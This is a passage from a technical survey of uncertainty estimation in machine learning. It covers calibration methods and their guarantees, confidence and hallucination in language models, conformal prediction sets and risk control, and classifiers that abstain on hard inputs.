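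Bayesian methods average predictions over many settings of the weights. They start from a prior and compute a posterior, in which each setting's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the training labels. The exact posterior of a deep network is too hard to compute, so developers approximate it. Variational inference usually gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution and chooses the means and spreads to minimize the training log loss plus the KL divergence from the prior, the same divergence as in PAC-Bayes bounds. Storing a mean and a spread for each weight doubles the number of parameters. Monte Carlo dropout, a simpler method, keeps dropout on during prediction, runs the network several times with different random units off, and averages the results.

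Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether these methods still work after a distribution shift. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities to test images. These are the ECEs over the distorted test sets:

| Method | CIFAR-10: median / upper quartile | ImageNet: median / upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 |
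| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 / 0.187 | not reported |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 |

On distorted images, temperature scaling tuned on clean images was better than no correction, but the ECE was still at least 18 percentage points on a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets. On shifted online-advertising data, temperature scaling was slightly worse than no correction. Ensembles did best on severely distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. But they also fail when the inputs are unfamiliar enough. In a test on bacterial DNA that included classes absent from training, fewer than 65 percent of predictions made with at least 0.9 confidence were right, even for the best method.

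The trend Guo and colleagues saw did not last. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models in 2021 and found that some of the newest and most accurate, including vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened more slowly under distribution shift. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference. For one network, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, but they don't know why, so we have little basis for predicting how well calibrated the next architecture will be.

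### What can be proved about calibration

The easiest method to analyze is histogram binning. The developer fixes B bins, measures how often the model is right in each bin on held-out examples, and reports that frequency as the confidence. Each bin is then a small held-out test. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the bins, with probability at least 1 − δ every reported confidence is within

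√( ln(2B/δ) / (2k) )

of the true frequency in its bin, where k is the number of examples per bin. With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, this is 5.5 percentage points for ten bins and 20 points for 100.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove a similar bound that is tighter for bins in which nearly all labels are the same. They also show that, for two labels, a method can guarantee calibration under every distribution only if it sorts the inputs into at most countably many groups and assigns each group one confidence. In practice, this means a finite number of bins. Temperature scaling cannot give this guarantee because it turns different scores into different confidences.

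Suppose the model gives every example a different score. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the right confidence is 0.5 at every score. But if they follow a fixed rule that looks just as irregular, the right confidence is either 0 or 1, depending on the score. A sample with one label per score can't distinguish these cases, and no confidence value is close to correct in both. Within a wide bin of scores, however, about half the labels are positive in either case, so a reported frequency of 0.5 is correct for the bin.

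This impossibility result, like those of Gastpar and colleagues, concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that temperature scaling works badly on photographs. If the true frequency changes smoothly with the score, examples with similar scores can be pooled to estimate it. But Kumar and colleagues note that nobody can verify such smoothness from data.

Kumar and colleagues combine the two methods. They first fit a smooth correction, then replace its values within each bin by their average. To reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, histogram binning needs on the order of B/ε² examples, while the combination needs about 1/ε² + B. With 100 bins and ε = 0.02, histogram binning needs 250,000 examples and the combination needs 2,600, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee is only that the result is nearly as well calibrated as the best correction in the chosen family, so the saving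 depends on that family containing a good correction. Checking the result takes more data than producing it. To estimate a calibration error of 0.02 to within a constant factor, the standard formula needs about 250,000 examples, and a version that subtracts the expected noise needs about 25,000.

Another approach is to measure how much a user could gain by adjusting the predictions before acting on them. The number of examples needed to test for this depends on which adjustments are allowed. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that if the adjustments, turned into yes-or-no rules, form a class of VC dimension d, then on the order of d ln(1/ε)/ε² examples are enough and at least about √d are necessary.

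### Calibration for every group

Calibration is an average over all inputs with the same confidence, so it can hide large errors in a subgroup. Suppose a filter assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every message, and 4 percent of messages are in Welsh. If it is right on 92 percent of the other messages and 42 percent of the Welsh ones, it is right on exactly 90 percent overall, so it is perfectly calibrated.

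Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and proved that it is achievable for any collection of large groups, using a predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. An algorithm can achieve it by repeatedly finding a group and a predicted probability where the average outcome differs from the prediction by at least α, then shifting those predictions to match the average outcome. If the inputs involved make up a share s of the data, each correction lowers the expected squared error by at least sα², so the process must stop.

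*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how many examples this takes. To reach error ε, plain calibration needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, because a constant prediction close to the base rate is enough. Multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a million examples instead of 10,000. If the number of groups is fixed, the rate is again 1/ε².

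This theorem weights each group's error by the group's size. The filter's error on Welsh messages is 48 percentage points, but they make up only 4 percent of the data, so the weighted error is 0.019. This filter would satisfy a guarantee with ε = 0.02. Limiting the error on Welsh messages to 5 percentage points would require ε = 0.002, which makes 1/ε³ equal to 125 million. Someone also has to think of Welsh speakers as a group beforehand, or choose a collection of groups rich enough to include them.

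### Two kinds of confidence in language models

A language model's confidence can be measured from its token probabilities or from what it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in answer B. Free-form answers are harder to measure because an answer's probability is split among its possible wordings. One solution is to sample many answers, group those with the same meaning and use each group's share of the samples as the confidence in that answer. The model can also write that it is 80 percent sure. This stated confidence is generated text, and it need not match the token probabilities.

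Pretraining minimizes the log loss, a proper scoring rule, so base models (models that have had only pretraining) should have calibrated token probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, are also calibrated on the meanings of their answers. This calibration can break down when a model reasons at length before answering. The proposed explanation is that calibration on meaning requires the model to predict the distribution of its possible answers before it starts to write.

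Later training can damage this calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so after reinforcement learning. To see how this can happen, suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time when it picks A and 30 percent when it picks B. If training gives one point per right answer, choosing A with probability q earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average. This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the probability of A towards 1, even though A is still right only 70 percent of the time.

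*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with the log loss were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences between pairs of answers was significantly miscalibrated. However, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found that fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it worsened it.

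### Calibration and false statements

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, commonly called hallucinations. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that, for some facts, hallucination follows from calibration itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by comparing the task of generating true statements with that of recognizing them.

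Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors, and the base model generates text from its own distribution. The model can serve as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test data for this classifier are an even mix of statements drawn from p and errors drawn uniformly at random from E.

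1. Twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of valid statements, drawn from p, that it rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts.
2. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors accepted is therefore at most the probability that the model generates one of them.
3. Let δ be the difference between how often statements from p and statements from the model fall above the threshold. The share of valid statements rejected is at most δ plus the probability that the model generates something below the threshold. That something is either an error or one of the |V| valid statements, which each have a probability of at most 1/|E|.

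Adding these up gives

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. If δ isn't zero, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would lower the log loss, so pretraining tends to make δ small.

Now consider birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model can't recognize the birthday of someone who never appears in its training text. Alan Turing's estimator says that the chance of meeting something new is about the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. If s is the share of N birthday statements that concern people mentioned only once, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99 percent,

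rate of generated errors ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With s = 0.2 and a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 18 percent for 100 million statements, 8 percent for one million, and vacuous for 10,000. According to *Innovation* (2026), without an extra assumption about the facts, the 2023 version of the argument also becomes vacuous once the body of text is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

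These theorems concern how often a base model generates each text, so they don't make hallucination inevitable, despite the 2023 paper's title. A program that answers a few questions from a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. A fine-tuned model could also give a birthday and add that its confidence is 1 in 365, which would be well calibrated in the sense that matters to a user.

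Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't admit ignorance more often because of how they are graded. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, or nine points when t = 0.9. An answer that is right with probability p then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from grading.

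Training can also reward calibration directly. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed giving a model one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score of its stated confidence q. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states p as its confidence. Without the point for being right, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. But the method only works on questions with checkable answers, and good calibration on these may not carry over to other questions.

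### Measurements on current models

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which models also state their confidence. Its calibration error is the square root of the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists results from February 2026. The last column gives the approximate calibration error of a model with the same accuracy that always claimed to be certain:

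| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | If always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |

By November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* had an accuracy of 54.8 percent and a calibration error of 39. Its error would have been 45 if it had always claimed certainty. The second-place model had an accuracy of 46.5 percent and an error of only 20. When the exam was first published, the models tested had errors above 80. Part of the improvement since then comes from higher accuracy, because an overconfident model that is right more often has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy.

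The exam probably makes models look worse calibrated than they are on ordinary questions, because its makers kept only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. If a model is perfectly calibrated on a large pool of questions and someone removes the ones it answered correctly, its confidence on the rest will be far too high. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but the same questions may mislead them too. The answer key also contains errors, which lower the measured accuracy.

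Other tests suggest that difficulty affects calibration in general. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones, so a single temperature can't correct both. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 private questions and compared their Brier scores. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. Two did better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better. With only 200 questions, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in each Brier score only to about 0.10, although comparing models on the same questions is more precise.

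A model's stated confidence can be informative even if the percentages are wrong. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Across all pairs of a conjecture it settled and a conjecture it didn't, the settled one had the higher stated chance about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random scores. Someone deciding which problems to try first could use this ranking without trusting the percentages.

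### Acting on a stated probability

Calibration is most useful for repeated decisions on similar inputs. If missing a harmful message is 50 times as bad as having a person review a message, a developer should send a reviewer every message to which the filter assigns a probability of harm above 0.02. If the probabilities are calibrated, this rule has the lowest average loss of any rule based on them, even if the developer doesn't know which messages the filter has misjudged.

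Verifying a low probability takes as many examples as any other held-out test. Showing with 95 percent confidence that messages rated 0.001 are harmful no more often than that takes about 3,000 of them, none harmful. The result doesn't apply to messages that an attacker has worded to get a low rating.

The distribution also changes when people use a model in practice. Developers calibrate on questions with known answers, while users tend to ask questions they can't answer themselves, which may be harder. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes a recalibration method, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong. Mistakes can also be correlated. If a thousand people ask the same medical question and the model gives them all the same answer with a confidence of 0.9, they will all be given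 a right answer or all be given a wrong one, rather than about a hundred of them being given a wrong one.

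## Prediction sets with finite-sample coverage

Without assumptions about the data, a developer can guarantee calibrated probabilities only for coarse groups of inputs. A prediction set is easier to guarantee. It is a list of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The set might be "cat" for a clear photograph and "cat, fox or dog" for a blurred one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, builds such sets from the output of any model.

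### From scores to sets

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and n labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration set. To cover the right label with probability at least 1 − α:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the model considers label y a bad fit for input x. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability the network gives to y.
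2. Compute the score of the correct label for every calibration example.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 900. If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every label that the network gives a probability of at least 0.15. For a photograph to which the network assigns 0.60 for "cat", 0.25 for "fox" and 0.10 for "dog", the set contains "cat" and "fox". When the model predicts a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the score can be the size of the error, and the set is then an interval around the prediction.

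The proof of coverage assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from an archive. If there are no ties, the score of the new example's correct label is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when pooled with the 999 calibration scores. The set contains the correct label exactly when this score is at or below the 900th smallest calibration score, which means its rank is at most 900. This happens with probability 900/1,000.

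Ties can only raise the coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result that, without ties, coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. A useful 90 percent guarantee therefore requires at least nine calibration examples, and a 99.9 percent guarantee requires at least 999.

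### The luck of the calibration set

The 90 percent is an average over both new inputs and calibration sets. A developer has only one calibration set, and its coverage may be below 90 percent. Replacing each score with the share of the population that has a lower score shows how much the coverage varies. If the scores have a continuous distribution, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the data. The coverage of the threshold is then the 900th smallest of 999 uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution with mean 0.9. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give the general formula for its variance in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* as α(1 − α)/(n + 2) when no rounding is needed, so the standard deviation here is about 0.0095. About 2 percent of calibration sets give a coverage below 88 percent. *Conformal Prediction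 via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration set occurs.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a guarantee in PAC form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the sets miss the right label at a rate of at most

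α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 999 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.039. To be 95 percent sure of 90 percent coverage, a developer would have to aim for 93.9 percent and use the 939th smallest score as the threshold. Vovk also gives an exact binomial version, which allows the 915th smallest score to be the threshold.

As Vovk notes, the calculation is almost the same as for an ordinary held-out test. The difference is that the developer fixes the number of mistakes in advance and adjusts the threshold until the predictor makes that many.

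### Sets from a deep network

After training, only the threshold remains to be chosen, so the size of the network doesn't affect the guarantee. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) connect this to learning theory in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*. For a fixed network, choosing the threshold amounts to learning a classifier from a class of VC dimension 1.

In one experiment, a ResNet was calibrated on 20,000 ImageNet images so that its prediction sets would miss the right label on at most 1 percent of new images, with a failure probability of δ = 10⁻⁵. Even with a VC dimension of 1, the standard VC bound adds 3.5 percentage points to the observed miss rate, so no threshold could meet the 1 percent target. The exact binomial calculation allows about 140 misses among the 20,000 images. If the threshold must produce no misses on the calibration set, the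 binomial calculation needs about 1,150 images and the VC bound needs about 271,000.

The sets were considerably larger for images that the network misclassified. They also shrank as the networks' test error fell, from AlexNet (47.8 percent) to GoogLeNet (29.4 percent) to ResNet (21.3 percent). Park and colleagues compared their method with adding labels until the network's probabilities summed to 99 percent. After temperature scaling, this baseline came close to the target miss rate on ImageNet, but its sets were much larger.

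The theorem does not explain why the ResNet does well. A network that assigned random probabilities to 1,000 labels would also satisfy a 90 percent guarantee, with sets of about 900 labels. A better network gives smaller sets, but the theorem does not limit their size, so a developer has to measure it.

### Losses other than a missed label

An X-ray may show five findings, and a system that lists four of them is better than one that lists none. Suppose the loss is the share of true findings missing from the list. This lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the threshold lets more findings in. For such losses, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed conformal risk control, which chooses the smallest threshold that satisfies

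(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the largest loss the new example could have. The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. With 999 examples and α = 0.1, the total calibration loss may be up to 99. If the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, up to 99 labels can be missed, so the threshold is again the 900th smallest score.

Some losses can both rise and fall as a threshold increases, and some systems have several thresholds. Learn Then Test, another method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, covers both cases. As Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conformal Language Modeling*, it treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis. The developer computes the probability of seeing so few calibration failures if the setting's true failure rate were ε, and keeps the setting only if this probability is low enough after a correction for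 the number of settings tried. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes has a risk of at most ε, so the developer can pick the most useful one. With 1,000 examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a single setting passes with at most 84 failures. If the developer tries 100 settings and corrects with the union bound, the limit falls to 69. Sometimes no setting passes, and the developer has to abandon the task or return every possible label.

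### Can every input have the same coverage?

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25. Calibration can also hold on average and fail for a subgroup, as with the filter that misjudged Welsh messages.

Coverage can also depend on the size of the set. Suppose 60 percent of sets contain a single label, which is right 85 percent of the time, and the larger sets contain the right label 97.5 percent of the time. Average coverage is 90 percent, but a doctor who acts only on single-label sets will be wrong 15 percent of the time.

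Ideally, the prediction set for each input would have 90 percent coverage of its own. Vovk's paper includes a proof that no method can guarantee this for every distribution and still return informative sets, unless individual inputs recur. Any label y could be the correct one throughout a region around an input x so small that the sample almost certainly contains nothing from it. The method couldn't detect this from the data, so it has to include y in the set for x at least 90 percent of the time. The same is true of every other label. With 1,000 labels, the expected set at such an input therefore has at least 900 labels, which is no better than the sets from a random network.

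Barber and colleagues examined a weaker requirement, 95 percent coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Any method with 99.5 percent coverage overall meets it, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most 5 percent of it. But such intervals can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better. The requirement is too strong because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of inputs that have nothing in common except that the method fails on them.

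Restricting the groups makes the problem feasible. If each group makes up at least a share g of the population, Barber and colleagues' method works well when the VC dimension of the collection of groups is far below gn/(ln n)². For a few groups named in advance, a developer can calibrate each one separately, as Vovk describes. If 40 of the 999 calibration messages are in Welsh, the threshold for Welsh is the 37th smallest of those 40 scores. The average coverage is again about 90 percent, but its standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.95 with all 999 messages.

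Other methods try to improve coverage for individual inputs but don't guarantee it for each one. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several that have worked in experiments, including weighting some calibration examples more heavily and learning scores that adapt to the input.

### When the distribution changes

Exchangeability fails if new inputs come from a different distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. They weight each calibration example by the likelihood ratio w(x), the density of its input under the new distribution divided by its density under the old. The threshold is a weighted quantile of the scores, with the new input's own weight assigned to a score of infinity.

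Suppose newsletters make up 10 percent of the calibration messages and 30 percent of a new user's messages. Each newsletter gets a weight of 3 and every other message a weight of 0.78. The effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², is then about 690 for 1,000 calibration messages. The coverage therefore varies more from one calibration set to another.

In an experiment on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, Tibshirani and colleagues aimed for 90 percent coverage and averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data:

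| Test data and method | Average coverage (%) |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2 |
| Shifted inputs, ordinary method | 82.2 |
| Shifted inputs, true weights | 90.8 |
| Shifted inputs, estimated weights | 91.0 |

To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell the calibration inputs from the new ones. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p). This worked well when each input was five numbers, though one of their two classifiers sometimes gave p = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped p at 0.99. With photographs or text, a classifier can often tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, and a handful of calibration examples would then get nearly all the total weight. Weighting also can't help if the labels have changed, as with the user who disagreed with everyone else about newsletters.

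Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a different approach in 2021 for predictions made one after another. Their method keeps a working miss rate αₜ, uses it to compute the set at step t, and updates it once the true label is known:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. Each miss makes the next set larger, and each success makes it slightly smaller. If αₜ falls below zero, the set contains every label and can't miss. If it rises above one, the set is empty and must miss. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates shows that, for α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0.1, the miss rate over T steps differs from 10 percent by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.005 and 10,000 steps, that is 1.8 percentage points.

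This result needs no assumption about the data, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs. But the true label has to arrive after each prediction, which rules out many uses. The guarantee also covers only the long-run miss rate, which useless predictions can easily satisfy. For example, a program that returned every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would miss exactly 10 percent of the time.

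### Sets of sampled answers

A language model can write too many answers to score them all, so Quach and colleagues sample answers one at a time. They discard an answer if the model gave it a low probability or if it is too similar to an earlier one, and they stop when a measure of confidence in the whole set is high enough. They calibrate the thresholds for these three rules with Learn Then Test. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the set contains at least one acceptable answer for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new prompts.

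If each sample were independently correct with probability 0.3, seven samples would include a correct answer at least 90 percent of the time. But real samples share the model's errors, so drawing more may not help. Quach and colleagues allowed at most 20 samples per prompt, so they could not achieve the lowest failure rates.

They tested the method on trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports. The average failure rate was often close to the target and never above it in all three. For trivia, sets based on the model's probabilities were on average less than half the size of sets that used a fixed number of samples. However, an output counted as acceptable if it passed an automatic check. A summary passed if it shared enough wording with a human one, and an X-ray report passed if another model extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report. The guarantee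 covers only agreement with these checks, so a report that passes may still contain a medical error.

### Removing unsupported claims

A reader usually wants one reliable answer rather than a set of candidates. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into claims, score each claim and delete those that score below a cutoff. One of their scores counts how often a claim recurs in five other answers to the same prompt. For each calibration answer, they find the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim, and then take a quantile of these cutoffs as before. With probability at least 1 − α, the reference material then supports every claim left in a new answer.

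They applied this to GPT-4 on 50 prompts from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand. About 25 percent of its biographies contained no false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80 percent but removed around half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth had a similar effect.

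An answer with no claims would satisfy the guarantee, and a shorter answer may be much less useful. After filtering, the biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore kept his dates and the fact that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia, but lost everything about his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian.

Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on half of the prompts and tested on the other half, over 1,000 random splits. Average coverage closely matched the target, but coverage on individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, as expected with only 25 calibration prompts. Average coverage also hides differences between topics. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard methods miss the target within some categories of prompts, and that adapting the threshold to the prompt improves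 coverage within categories while keeping the average guarantee.

### Chains of reasoning and agents

Deleting claims one by one works poorly for a chain of reasoning, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by recording which steps depend on which and keeping a step only if the steps that support it also remain. On mathematics problems, they reached 90 percent coverage under this stricter definition while keeping at least 80 percent of the original claims.

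*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also works with a graph of reasoning steps, and sets separate targets for keeping no false steps and for losing no correct ones. Its method met both targets on every dataset tested, with coverage close to the chosen level. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to questions that a system answers by following links through a database of facts, and scores whole paths instead of final answers. The theorem predicts coverage near the target when the calibration and test questions come from the same collection, so the amount of correct reasoning each method keeps is a better basis for comparing them.

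An agent's chances of a miss add up over many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has a set with 95 percent coverage, the union bound gives no guarantee that all 20 sets contain the true value. A developer can avoid this by treating a complete run as one example. Park and colleagues did so for a simulated running robot, using 5,000 recorded runs to calibrate sets for its whole path over 20 time steps. But each run then counts as only one calibration example, however many steps it contains.

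Their guarantee also assumes that the robot's policy stays the same. If an agent starts using its prediction sets to choose actions, it will reach different situations from those in the calibration runs. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a weighted method for one step of such feedback, in which the new inputs depend on the earlier data. To compute the weights, a developer must know how the earlier data changed the probability of each new input, which is rarely possible for an agent that browses the web or edits software.

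## Learners that abstain or ask for help

A prediction set that lists nearly every label gives a user little information. The system can instead abstain on difficult inputs and pass them to a person. Selective classification is the study of classifiers that can abstain on some inputs.

### Answering above a confidence threshold

The simplest rule is to answer only when the network's confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers but also lowers the share of inputs answered. Papers on abstention often call this share "coverage", a term that has a different meaning for prediction sets. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated for the rule to work well, as long as wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

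*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to choose the confidence threshold above which a trained network answers. The procedure sorts m fresh labelled examples by confidence, then tests about log₂ m candidate thresholds in a binary search for the lowest one that meets a target error rate. For each candidate, it counts the mistakes among the examples above the threshold and computes an exact binomial upper limit on the error rate, with the failure probability δ split equally among the candidates. If new inputs come from the same distribution as these examples, all the limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will answer any particular share of inputs.

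These were the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with δ = 0.001, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five:

| Target error (%) | Share of test images answered (%) | Error on those answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 59.4 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 88.5 | 4.64 |
| 7 | 94.8 | 6.29 |

When only the top label counted, the network could answer 26 percent of images at the 2 percent error target. Geifman and El-Yaniv called the result of answering 59 percent of images unprecedented in 2017, but the published error limit seems slightly too low. The network made about 270 mistakes in 14,850 answers on the roughly 25,000 images used to set that threshold, and the binomial formula gives a limit of about 2.3 percent for those counts at the stated confidence.

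### When every answer must be accurate

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a much stricter model. An adversary picks a target function from a known class and presents inputs one at a time. The learner either answers or returns "I don't know", in which case it observes the correct output, possibly with noise. The run fails if any answer is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" responses must stay below a fixed bound, however long the run.

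For a finite class H without noise, the learner can keep a list of all the functions that fit the outputs so far. It answers if they agree on the new input and returns "I don't know" if they don't. Each time it abstains, the correct output rules out at least one function, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times. Some classes need far fewer abstentions, such as linear functions of d numbers, which need only d because the learner can calculate the output for any linear combination of earlier inputs. The same algebra modulo 2 gives a limit of 100 abstentions for parities on 100 bits, which are infeasible to learn by gradient descent on large batches.

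Other classes need few examples for PAC learning but force a learner that must never be wrong to abstain an enormous number of times. Suppose a filter records which of 100 words occur in each message, and a message is harmful if it contains every word on a secret list. There are 2^100 possible lists, so, as with parities on 100 bits, 1,479 random examples are enough for PAC learning. Suppose an adversary then presents messages that each contain exactly 50 of the words, a different 50 each time, and all of them so far have been harmless. The next message is harmful if the secret list consists of exactly its 50 words, but harmless if the list contains all 100 words. Both lists fit everything the learner has seen, so it has to return "I don't know". This happens with each of the roughly 10^29 messages of this kind. By contrast, a learner that may make mistakes can call every doubtful message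 harmless and, according to Li and colleagues, will be wrong at most 101 times.

The list-keeping method is useless for a large neural network. Such networks can fit random labels, so among the weight settings that fit all the earlier data, some will give a new input one label and some will give it the other. The learner would therefore abstain on every new input.

### Arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow some mistakes but make no assumption about the test inputs. The learner receives n labelled inputs from a distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from any other distribution Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it. The theorem limits two quantities:

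- the probability that an input from Q is in S and h labels it wrongly,
- the probability that an input from P is outside S, so that the learner abstains.

The second quantity concerns P because nobody can limit abstention on Q in general. If every test input is unlike the training data, the learner may have to abstain on all of them. Suppose the true labelling rule belongs to a class of VC dimension d, and let

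ε* = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on Q is at most 2ε* and the abstention rate on P is at most ε*. For half-planes with δ = 0.01 and a million inputs of each kind, the limits are 3.7 percent for error and 1.9 percent for abstention.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled inputs, with no training mistakes.
2. Search the class for another predictor that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a share ε* of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
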